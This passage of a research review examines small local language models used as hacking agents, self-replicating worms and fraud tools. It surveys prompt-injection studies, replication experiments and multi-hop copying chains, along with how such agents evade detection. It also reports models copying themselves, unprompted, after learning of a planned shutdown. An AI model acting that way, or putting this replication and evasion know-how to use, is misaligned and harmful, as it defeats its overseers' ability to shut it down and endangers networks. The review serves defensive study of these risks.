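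| Same model | Security puzzles | 23% | 39% | A harness that separates planning from doing |
| Fleshman and Lucas, Chrome's model | Key in an archive | 60% | 82% | A written plan and a checklist |
| *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, 7 and 8 billion parameters | Privilege escalation | 8% | 67% | A better harness and guidance |
| *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, 4 billion parameters | Privilege escalation | 41% | 93% | Specialised training |

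Retries are the simplest kind of help, because the attacker only has to run the agent again. They help when the agent failed through bad luck. If luck had been the only problem on the security puzzles, a model that solved 25% at the first attempt would have solved 76% within five. It solved 41%, so most of the remaining puzzles were presumably beyond it. Retries may help even less on a live network, where earlier attempts have lasting effects.

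Nordio and Lotto's harness splits the work between copies of the model. One copy proposes strategies, while another starts with an empty context window, carries out one strategy and sends back a short report. The planner receives only these reports, so long and confusing tool output never reaches it. The larger Gemma 4 model did nearly as well this way as with five plain attempts, and it used 36% fewer tokens. The smaller one did no better than with two plain attempts, which used far fewer tokens. The planner overcomplicated easy puzzles, so the researchers used it only after a plain attempt had failed. The larger model still could not solve 58% of the puzzles by either method.

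The step-by-step descriptions in Naples and Madrid had much the same effect. This kind of help benefits fairly capable models most and can harm weaker ones. The Toronto worm's developers suspected that small models mainly lack knowledge, which a harness can supply as text. These results support that suspicion, but only for models that can use the text.

Specialised training produced the highest final score. The model trained on automatically generated machines, where a program could check whether it had gained administrator privileges. It then scored within seven percentage points of a frontier model on this one task. All its remaining failures involved the one family of flaws that the researchers had left out of its training, so it may have learned particular flaws better than the general skill of finding them. Still, its score is strong evidence that the low scores of off-the-shelf models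 don't show the limit of what small models can do.

### Who supplies the skill

In most of these successes, a person who understood the job had already done the hardest part. Fleshman and Lucas wrote the plan, and You and colleagues wrote the rules that ranked the services. The step-by-step descriptions that Hortea and colleagues gave their models were already close to programs, and anyone who could write one could probably have written the code. NYU's Tandon School of Engineering says in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that its prototype shows how models could carry out complete attacks without the need for coding knowledge. This may be true for someone who uses the finished program, but its makers needed that knowledge to write the harness, divide the attack into small tasks and give the model an outline of the encryption method.

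An expert therefore gains little skill from a small model, but may save time and get more varied code. In the NYU tests, no two programs were identical, even when they came from the same instructions, which makes them harder to detect for antivirus software that looks for known code.

Beginners are in a different position because plans, harnesses and trained weights are all files that people can copy. One skilled person could prepare them for thousands of unskilled people to use. Criminals have long sold ready-made attacks in this way, as exploit kits that take little understanding to run. A local agent gives a beginner something new only if it can handle situations its maker didn't foresee, and the small models in these tests were weakest at this. The Virginia agent got stuck whenever the next step wasn't obvious, Chrome's model planned poorly without a written plan, and the specially trained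 model failed only on kinds of flaws it had never practised on.

To measure what a small model adds for a beginner, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary script that follows the same plan, running both the model and the script on machines the plan's author had never seen. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Agents that turn against their owners

A local agent can also harm the person who runs it. An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages, emails and documents an agent reads, which the model then mistakes for its owner's instructions. This is called prompt injection, and it lets an attacker use the owner's agent, with all its access, without installing a model. Small models seem easier to mislead. Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, got OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model to write a hidden weakness into a program in 95 of 100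 tries, while GPT-5 resisted the same trick in a few spot checks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), small models followed hostile instructions on plain-text web pages 8.0% of the time, against 2.4–3.4% for other models. But larger models are not always harder to mislead. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about three times as often as against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that, in a public competition with 13 models, model family and training mattered more than general ability.

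You et al. suggest that defenders could feed false scan results to an intruder's agent, because their own agent relied entirely on its scan results. They haven't tested this.

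## Whether local agents can copy themselves and spread

To spread, an agent must get into a machine, as in the tests above, and then repeat the process from there. Zhou and Freeman divide this into five steps, which Centrum.cz lists: find a target, gain the right to run code on it, move the model's weights and harness across, get the model running on the new hardware, and start again from the new machine. Several groups have tested these steps, and since May 2026 some have tested most of them in one unbroken run. Every group made at least one step easy, though the step varied.

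### Copying without breaking in

In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from Fudan University, reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. OpenAI and Google had recently given their own flagship models the lowest risk rating for this ability. A LessWrong review, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self replicating red*, called the experiment rather crude. The researchers had run few trials, and the task was mostly to copy a running system to another file system in about 30 steps. Most of those steps involved writing code and typing commands, which language models already did well.

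In the group's next, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 32 models, with ten trials each, and 11 models succeeded at least once. A trial counted as a success only if the copied model and harness were both running and answering queries without relying on the original. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smaller model's one success in ten trials is too little data to estimate its true rate well, but it shows that a model small enough for a home computer could copy itself.

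The agents in this study already had access to the target, a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, so the study did not test whether they could break in.

In RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how an agent obtains computing power, steals weights, sets up copies and keeps them running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. Models did well at obtaining computing power and badly at setting up copies on it and keeping access. But the tasks were tested separately, and UK AISI cautioned that passing all of them would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

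### Breaking in and carrying the model along

Air and colleagues, at Palisade, tested breaking in and copying together. Each run used two isolated environments on a server with data-centre graphics processors. One held the agent, and the other held a website with one planted security flaw. The website also stored the login details of the machine it ran on. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in, take the login details and pass them to a second agent, which would copy the model and harness to the target machine. The second agent started with an empty context window, so output from the break-in didn't take up space in it. A run counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests.

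The most important result for small models comes from Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the test, it had a graphics card with 80 GB of memory. It refused the task in 11 of 59 runs, and the table shows what happened in the other 48.

| Step | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|
| Found the website | 48 |
| Obtained the login details | 28 |
| Gained full control of the target | 28 |
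| Started the second agent | 27 |
| Copied the weights | 27 |
| Had a copy that answered requests | 16 |

In 20 of the 48 runs the agent never got the login details, and in 11 it copied the weights but could not get the model running. Together these account for nearly all the failures. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to full context windows and transfers that timed out, which a better harness might fix. The 33% success rate comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

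A newer model did better than a larger one from Alibaba's previous generation. The larger model, with 122 billion parameters, produced working copies in 9 of 47 runs, though it used a different harness. A 35-billion-parameter model from the previous generation produced none in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31.

The group then let Qwen3.6-27B run in a chain. Starting from a rented server in Canada with a single prompt, it reached servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different planted flaw on each. On each server it copied itself and set the copy to attack the next target. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes. The agent didn't have to search for its targets, because the researchers had set up each server so that the same name always led to the next one. A single completed chain also doesn't show how often such chains would succeed.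 If each hop had the 33% success rate of the first test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

In a longer series of tests, the 122-billion-parameter model produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 327 of the 421 runs at the third hop. Such refusals would slow a worm considerably, but Air and colleagues consider them a weak barrier because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

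Outside the laboratory, the agent would also face firewalls, limits on repeated requests and monitoring software. Real websites rarely store their servers' login details where a visitor could reach them. But Air and colleagues expect the biggest obstacle to be a step their test did not include: finding servers that have a suitable graphics processor, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can exploit.

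### Finding targets in an office network

Guan and colleagues did test the search, though inside a single network, an imitation company of 33 virtual machines that included servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The worm started on one machine and knew nothing about the others. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The copies reached as many as seven generations from the original. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, the researchers checked each machine independently instead of relying on the worm's logs.

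The worm succeeded in only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine. In two-thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code or used a tool incorrectly. In another quarter, it looked for the right type of flaw but in the wrong place.

The worm still took over 70% of the machines, because its copies kept returning to those where earlier attempts had failed. Retries helped much more here than on the security puzzles in Nordio and Lotto's study. One likely reason is that the copies shared every password they found, so later attempts could use passwords that earlier ones lacked. The researchers had also installed no active defences, so failed attempts had no consequences.

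People supplied much of the skill in the copying step. On its own, the model kept making syntax errors when it installed the software a new copy needed, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the worm, installed its components and started it. The model intervened when something went wrong. With these tools, copying succeeded on 88% of the machines the worm controlled.

The main runs also didn't test whether the worm could run entirely on its victims' hardware. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have graphics processors, but the researchers had only 30 for all their parallel experiments, so every copy sent its queries to a shared pool. In a separate test with real graphics processors in the target machines, the worm installed a model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than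 it would from a single capable machine.

It is also unclear whether the worm's model was small. The researchers say only that it came out in 2025 and fits on one card with 80 GB of memory. Such a card could hold a model of about 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each, three times the size that fits on a consumer card.

The worm also attacked three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the harness supplied, which included instructions for exploiting two of the flaws. A programmer could have turned the same instructions into a script, so the worm's advantage is that it can adapt them to each machine without a programmer. Guan and colleagues argue that a conventional worm with a large library of attacks would need a lot of engineering to choose among them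 and recover from failures. They may be right, but they did not test such a worm on the same network.

### Setting up on cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto agents ran on data-centre hardware. Zhou and Freeman examined whether an agent could set itself up on almost any hardware. According to IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*, they largely left out the step of breaking into a machine because earlier work had already shown that small models could exploit security flaws.

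In one experiment, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small Nvidia boards and Macs to data-centre chips. In another, described in the hardware section, 15 Android TV boxes together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second. Each box cost about $55 and held two layers of the model. Tom's Hardware points out that the boxes shared a fast local network. Boxes in different homes would be slower, because each token has to pass through all of them in turn.

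The third experiment tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The agent got into each one through a debugging port (a connection meant for developers) that required no password, then had to transfer files and start a model. The 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven devices in the other. None of the other open-weight models could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

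However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the devices. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, since nothing in the test showed that the installed model could continue alone. The experiments therefore show that a small model can do the setup and that a very large one can manage the spread but, as Tom's Hardware notes, not that a small model can do both.

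According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Zhou and Freeman say that the open port makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. That bound is very loose for a phone or an office computer. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner opens it in the developer settings. But the test's open port was realistic for some cheap TV boxes. Centrum.cz reports that these boxes leave the factory with the port open, and that Kimwolf spread through such devices.

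Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that access to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the small models no measurable benefit because they could not identify the right questions. This refines the Toronto group's idea that small models mainly lack knowledge. The Toronto harness chose the relevant information and gave it to the model, whereas Anthropic's small models had to identify what was missing.

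### What each test made easy

The table compares the four tests that required a complete copy or installation. None of them had active defences.

| Study | Finding the target | Getting in | Hardware for the model | What the agent installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers supplied it | Agent already had access | Researchers' own server | Its own model and harness |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Prompt named it | One planted flaw and stored login details | Suitable graphics processor on every target | Its own model and harness |
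| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Agent searched a network of 33 machines | At least one planted flaw on every machine | Shared pool | Its own harness |
| Zhou and Freeman | Agent searched a network of eight devices | Open port without a password | Separate server for the large model | A smaller model |

No single agent has achieved the best result from every row. The Palisade agent carried its whole model but didn't search for targets. The Toronto worm searched for targets, but every machine in its network had a weakness. The missing test would put a small model into a network where most machines are secure and few have a graphics processor, and require it to bring its own weights.

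Such a network would probably reduce the success rate a lot. If one machine in 20 had a flaw the agent could exploit, the agent would have to examine 20 machines on average to find one, whereas every machine the Toronto worm faced had such a flaw. The extra searches would be slow because each target takes hundreds of model queries. A harness could use an ordinary scanner to rule out most machines quickly, but the scanner would miss weaknesses that only show up on closer inspection, which are the ones where a model can help most.

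### When a population of agents grows

As with agents that use a remote model, the population grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. For an agent that carries its own model:

new copies per copy = days before removal × attempts per day on suitable machines × success rate

A suitable machine is one the agent can reach and that can host a copy. The figures in this table are invented.

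| Situation | Days before removal | Attempts per day | Success rate | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 30% | 3 |
| Slow transfers double the time per attempt | 10 | 0.5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Only one machine in five can run the model | 10 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Defenders remove copies sooner | 3 | 1 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Defenders are just as quick, but the model improves | 3 | 1 | 60% | 1.8 |

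In the starting case, each copy makes 3 new copies, so one copy leads to 243 in the fifth generation. If each made only 0.9, 100 copies would shrink to 59 in five generations. Because the terms multiply, two moderate obstacles can reduce spread as much as one large one. Slow transfers and removal after five days would together cut the starting rate from 3 new copies each to 0.75, although neither would stop the growth alone.

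In Palisade's experiment, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If an attempt took an hour and one in three succeeded, an agent would produce a copy every three hours. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant, whose figure Air and colleagues cite. In that time, a single agent could make 80 copies, each of which would be making more. The agents would run out of suitable servers long before the ten days were up, since only a small fraction of servers on the internet have the necessary graphics processors.

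The Toronto design eases that shortage by letting weaker machines share a model. But each weaker machine uses computing power without adding any, so copies may have to wait longer for answers. The worm could not operate in a school without a suitable graphics processor unless the school's machines could reach one elsewhere.

The Toronto worm did not grow exponentially either. It added machines at a roughly steady rate, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. It took about five days to reach half the network. Targets become scarce quickly in a network of 33 machines, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a worm would grow among thousands.

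The clean-up of Mirai gives a rough idea of how long a copy might last on household devices. IT-Administrator reports that 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected connections and notified the customers, compared with 74% without notification. If devices are cleaned at a constant rate, these figures imply that an infection lasts about 5.5 days on average with notification and 10.4 days without.

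At three to six days per setup, the 26-billion-parameter model would make 0.9 to 1.9 copies of itself on TV boxes if customers were notified, and 1.7 to 3.5 if they weren't. If setup took six days, notifying customers could therefore be enough to make the model die out instead of spreading.

Even these estimates favor the agent, because they assume that every setup works and that a group of 15 boxes lasts as long as a single box. If owners cleaned their boxes independently, a group would lose its first member after about 9 hours with notification, or 17 hours without. The model would then lack two of its layers and could produce nothing until another box took them over. An agent could keep spare boxes, but each copy would then need more devices. On the other hand, an agent with its files on disk could start again after a device restarted, whereas Mirai ran only in memory and was lost.

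Tom's Hardware makes a similar point about slowness, calculating that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take around 6,300 agent-years. But the copies would share that work, and in a population that keeps doubling, they would do most of it in the last few doublings. The total alone therefore doesn't rule out rapid growth.

### What defenders could see

A spreading agent produces more evidence than one that stays on a single machine. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new programs that serve a model, and network scans as signs of spreading. The first three are routine at a company that develops AI products. The agents in the study also varied their methods. They moved the weights in four ways, including a download from Hugging Face that nobody had suggested, and gave each copy different folders and startup scripts. A detection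 rule that looks for one particular method would therefore miss many copies.

The model's weights are one fairly stable sign that defenders can look for. If the agent copies a public model without changing it, the weights file is identical on every machine, however much the scripts around it differ. Security software could recognise the file and raise an alarm on machines where nobody has a reason to run a model. This wouldn't help much on an AI company's servers, where the same file may be there legitimately, and an agent could change the file by quantizing the model differently.

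The break-in itself leaves signs that are harder to mistake for normal work. The Toronto worm added its own login keys to one machine after another, reused the same passwords across the network and contacted its other copies through unusual ports. Its makers deliberately left out any means of concealment, but a criminal's version might delete logs or imitate normal traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

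Even so, some of the worm's traffic would be hard to hide. Each target required hundreds of queries, and machines without a graphics processor had to send their queries to machines with one. A company that records its internal traffic can notice if a thermostat starts exchanging text with a design workstation at all hours.

Defenders can also exploit this dependence. In a network like the one Guan and colleagues used, a company that isolated the five machines with graphics processors and blocked outside connections would leave the remaining copies of the worm with no model to query. Those copies would stay on their machines and could resume if a connection returned. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop the worm, because the others would share out the work, but that can't be true of a subset that includes every machine running the model.

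Dividing a network into separate zones would help contain the worm even before anyone detected it. In the Toronto test, every machine could reach every other, a setup the researchers describe as a worst case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that patching, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still cut off the worm's routes.

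Whether defenders have enough time depends on who monitors the network. Taking five days to reach half a network is slow for a worm, since conventional ones can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. But a company that took ten days to notice, the median Mandiant reports, would find that the worm had already reached more than half its network. This worm might be caught sooner, because it is noisy and the median includes careful intruders. On home networks, the internet provider is better placed than the owner to notice the worm, because its monitoring would show gigabyte-sized files and constant traffic between TV boxes.

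### Copying without instructions

In the three 2026 studies, people told the agents to spread. Live Science stresses that Palisade's models did not decide to reproduce on their own. The evidence on whether a model would do so unprompted comes mostly from contrived situations.

Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some trials, the system then copied itself to another machine without being asked. Air and colleagues cite another study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. They also report that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

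For a local agent, the difference may matter less because a person needs to give the instruction only once. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next. After the first instruction, the agent would keep spreading even if the person lost interest or lost control of it.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

According to Zhou and Freeman, even the least capable model that can complete the copying sequence is still too large for cheap devices to hold.

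They forecast that the two will meet by the end of 2026. The forecast's floor is GLM-5.2's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general tests. They call the date a rough estimate, and Infobae's reporter reads it as an order of magnitude rather than an exact date.

Pan and colleagues' tests give some support for using a general index, since only models above a certain score on a general benchmark copied themselves. But GLM-5.2 may be a poor guide to the minimum capability needed. It was the only open-weight model that passed, so a somewhat weaker one might pass too, which would bring the date forward. It is also unusually strong at security work. Axios reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. A small model could match its general score and still fall short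 on those tasks, or on long sequences of steps.

A better harness could reduce the capability a model needs to copy itself, even if no new model is released. Anthropic's small models had to work out the whole sequence themselves, while the Toronto worm had ready-made tools for copying. If someone wrote similar tools for TV boxes, a present-day model might complete the sequence, at least on the devices the tools covered, and the index would not change.

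Five months before the forecast, Palisade published a result showing that a small model had already passed the equivalent point on servers, though that hardware was familiar and had plenty of memory. The forecast therefore concerns cheap, unfamiliar devices. On those, a more capable model of the same size would still need a group of boxes, and would still take days to set up each copy unless it needed far fewer tokens.

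The end of 2026 is only weeks away. La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical in November, but it relied on the October experiments, so its account is not a new test of the forecast. Researchers could test the forecast directly by running each new model of up to 30 billion parameters through the same eight-device test, with the model installed on the devices instead of on a separate server. They would need more than five trials per model, because GLM-5.2's result of four complete successes in five is consistent with a true success rate from about 38% to 96%.

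## Fraud, impersonation and propaganda with small models

Small models are better suited to fraud and propaganda than to breaking into computers. Writing a scam email is a single step, so mistakes don't accumulate as they do in a long attack, and the sender loses almost nothing if an email convinces nobody. Small models also come closer to large ones at persuading people than at hacking. But fraudsters took billions of dollars a year before they had language models, so cheaper or better writing adds harm only where writing was limiting them.

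### How much computing a campaign needs

In January 2026 Puri asked how fast capable models are shrinking and how much computing some well-known campaigns would have needed if models had done the work. To measure the shrinking, Puri used a public leaderboard's scores for more than 5,000 open models and averaged each model's results on six general tests. For each date, Puri then found the size that a quarter of the models above a given average score fell below. The tenfold fall in a year mentioned earlier is the drop in this size when the cutoff is 35%.

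The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% is a middling result. Puri warns that developers may have trained their models to do well on these tests. The measure would also fall if people uploaded more small models that reached 35%, so it may overstate how fast small models are gaining real ability.

For the second question, Puri reconstructed four cases.

| Past case | What the models would have to produce | Time allowed |
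|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015, which lost over $46 million | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees | Two to four weeks |
| Automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts | Two to four weeks |
| DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images of real people | About 100,000 images | One to three months |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply in a live conversation | One to two seconds per reply |

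Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured how much work each email, image or spoken reply took. Puri then simulated thousands of variations to cover uncertainties such as email length and model size, which ranged from 2 to 30 billion parameters, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to be safe. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would still have been enough for every campaign.

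The result is plausible, at least for text. At 75 tokens per post, a 27-billion-parameter model running on the AMD graphics card from the hardware section could generate all 65,000 posts in two days.

The study measures computing but doesn't test whether anyone would have believed the emails or paid, which is its main gap. The Ubiquiti simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that the fraud requires, and getting that control may have been the hardest part. The Brexit network had 13,000 accounts, so each one posted about five times. Running that many accounts without losing them is much harder than writing five short posts for each, and a language model doesn't supply the accounts.

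### Why computing thresholds miss these uses

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that does well in one of the persuasion experiments below. Training it took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. US export controls don't cover the V100 or the Apple desktop chip in Puri's comparison either.

Puri argues against lowering the limits using estimates for five ordinary workloads. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 10⁵ and 10⁶ trillion operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements took ten times as much. Puri writes that all five needed more computing than any of the campaigns, which seems too strong. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 68,000 trillion operations to write the Brexit posts, far more than Puri's figures for a day of spam filtering or call-centre transcription.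 The argument still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the posts would also stop the protein research.

Puri offers the Brexit accounts as a counterexample to the claim that thresholds at least keep campaigns small. The accounts are thought to have influenced the vote, but Puri doesn't estimate how many votes they changed. Puri would rather have regulators test models directly for abilities such as deception, though a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Content filters can also be fooled, because the script for a phone scam can look much like ordinary telemarketing.

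### Whether small models can change people's minds

The best evidence on how model size affects persuasion comes from a study of political messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages about ten US issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a message written by the researchers, or nothing. A message from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points compared with reading nothing. Qwen1.5-7B, which would fit on a laptop, was not significantly less persuasive than the frontier models in the test, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

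None of the models in this experiment were significantly more persuasive than the messages people had written. Puri's summary that small models were more persuasive than a human control group is misleading, because the control group read no message.

Larger models were more persuasive on average. On the fitted curve, a model with 300 billion parameters scores nearly five points higher than one with 7 billion, so "not significantly less persuasive" doesn't mean equally persuasive. But much of the benefit came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the smallest models often failed to do. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. A small model that can reliably write a paragraph on the right subject may therefore have most of the persuasive skill that a short message needs.

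In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a written message from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B moved opinion by about 6 points, and by about 9 when it wrote at least twelve possible replies at every turn and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o also moved opinion by about 9 points.

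However, the second model was a specially trained version of GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's servers, so the system wasn't fully local. An attacker would have to train a replacement, and nobody has tested how well a small one would choose.

In the same conversations, giving the models personal information about the participants added less than one point, so tailoring arguments to each person may help less than many people fear. Around 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's factual claims were inaccurate, which would hardly deter a propagandist, and the share was similar for the much larger GPT-4.5.

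The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily spend that long arguing about politics with a machine. None of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to send money to a stranger, which is very different from moving their opinions by a few points.

Newer research provides little evidence about small models. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven suitable studies, all on GPT or Claude models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four newer frontier models, but no small ones, on 6,157 people.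 Today's small models probably persuade at least as well as those from 2024, but it is unclear how far they trail current frontier models.

### Phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. *GuardPhish* (2026) ran eight open models offline and gave them 800 phishing requests, divided equally among websites, emails, text messages and phone scripts. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, produced usable material for 86% of the email requests and 45% of the text-message requests. Phi-3, with 14 billion, did so for 89% of the email requests. Llama 3.1 8B produced a usable website for only 2.5% of requests, apparently because it tended not to answer. Nobody received the messages, so these figures measure only whether a model will write phishing material, not whether the material would fool anyone.

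How much this adds depends on how good existing phishing is. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared 6,000 real phishing emails with emails that models wrote using people's social media posts. Only 8.6% of the real emails aimed at particular targets met its standard for personalisation, against 75–92% of the models' emails. Other language models scored the emails. Two people checked whether the scoring models could recognise targeted phishing and agreed with them on 99% of 200 emails, but that doesn't show that recipients would find the personalised emails more convincing.

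The low figure for real emails may mean that criminals skip personalisation because it takes too long, in which case a model that does it in seconds would add a lot. Or they may skip it because generic messages work well enough, and then the model would add little. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 9–20% of people fell for phishing in controlled simulations. A gang with success rates anywhere near that would gain more from reaching more people than from writing better messages.

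Time savings are easier to demonstrate. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, cites a finding that models can produce personalised messages 96% faster than people. It also reports that commercial models generally write more convincing phishing than open ones, whose quality varies more. An attacker can partly make up for uneven quality by generating several versions and keeping the best, if they can tell which is best.

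### Cloned voices and faked faces

Imitating a voice or a face takes even less computing power than generating text. Puri cites an experiment in which people recognised artificial speech only about 60% of the time, and some of that speech came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. In another experiment, people identified artificial faces at about the same rate, slightly better than guessing. The model that generated the faces had fewer than a billion parameters.

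Recent listening tests give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same person. They said yes 59% of the time when the recordings were a real voice and its clone, compared with 27% when the clone was of somebody else. So cloning works, but even in this test listeners often judged a real voice and its clone to be different people.

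*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that people caught about 71% of fake recordings, close to the 73% in earlier research, but accepted only 64% of real recordings as genuine, down from 73%. People have become more suspicious of real speech, which could hurt fraudsters but also a bank, or a relative with a real emergency.

Familiarity with a voice may not protect victims much from a clone of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases, though it notes that results vary widely between studies. Unlike listeners in a test, who know that some voices are fake, a frightened parent on the phone may not consider the possibility.

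A live call is harder for a small computer than a recorded message, because the computer has to turn the victim's speech into text, write a reply and speak it within a second or two. Puri assumed replies of 10 to 30 tokens. By the speed formula in the hardware section, an 8-billion-parameter model on a thin laptop would need at least 1.2 seconds to write 30 tokens, which leaves little time for the speech models. The same model on a high-end graphics card would need about an eighth of a second.

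Fake sexual images are the clearest case of small local models adding harm. People downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies survived after the original site removed it. Blackmailers have used such images to demand money. Templates and cheap writers can't produce these images, and many hosted services refuse to, so a local model gives blackmailers something otherwise hard to get.

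### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that referred to AI. These 22,364 complaints were about 2% of the total and involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that refer to AI | Share |
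|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. The ransomware figure is far too low, because it usually leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims don't report an amount.

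The AI share is probably an undercount. PPC Land describes it as covering schemes that refer to AI, and a victim who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. But the count could include cases where AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading. None of these figures measures how much fraud used a small or local model.

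Puri cites business email compromise as a crime that generative AI is driving. Reported losses from it were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of only 3% over two years in which models improved greatly. Companies may have got better at checking payments, which would hide an effect of AI. Investment fraud grew by 89%, but it also depends on cryptocurrency prices and on how many people the gangs employ.

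Other official totals are similar in size but don't count AI-enabled fraud separately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Its total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies. Many victims never report, and the FTC estimates that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In Britain, losses from payments that victims approved rose 19% to £576 million, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026). Banks there blame AI for more convincing scams but don't say how much of the increase it caused.

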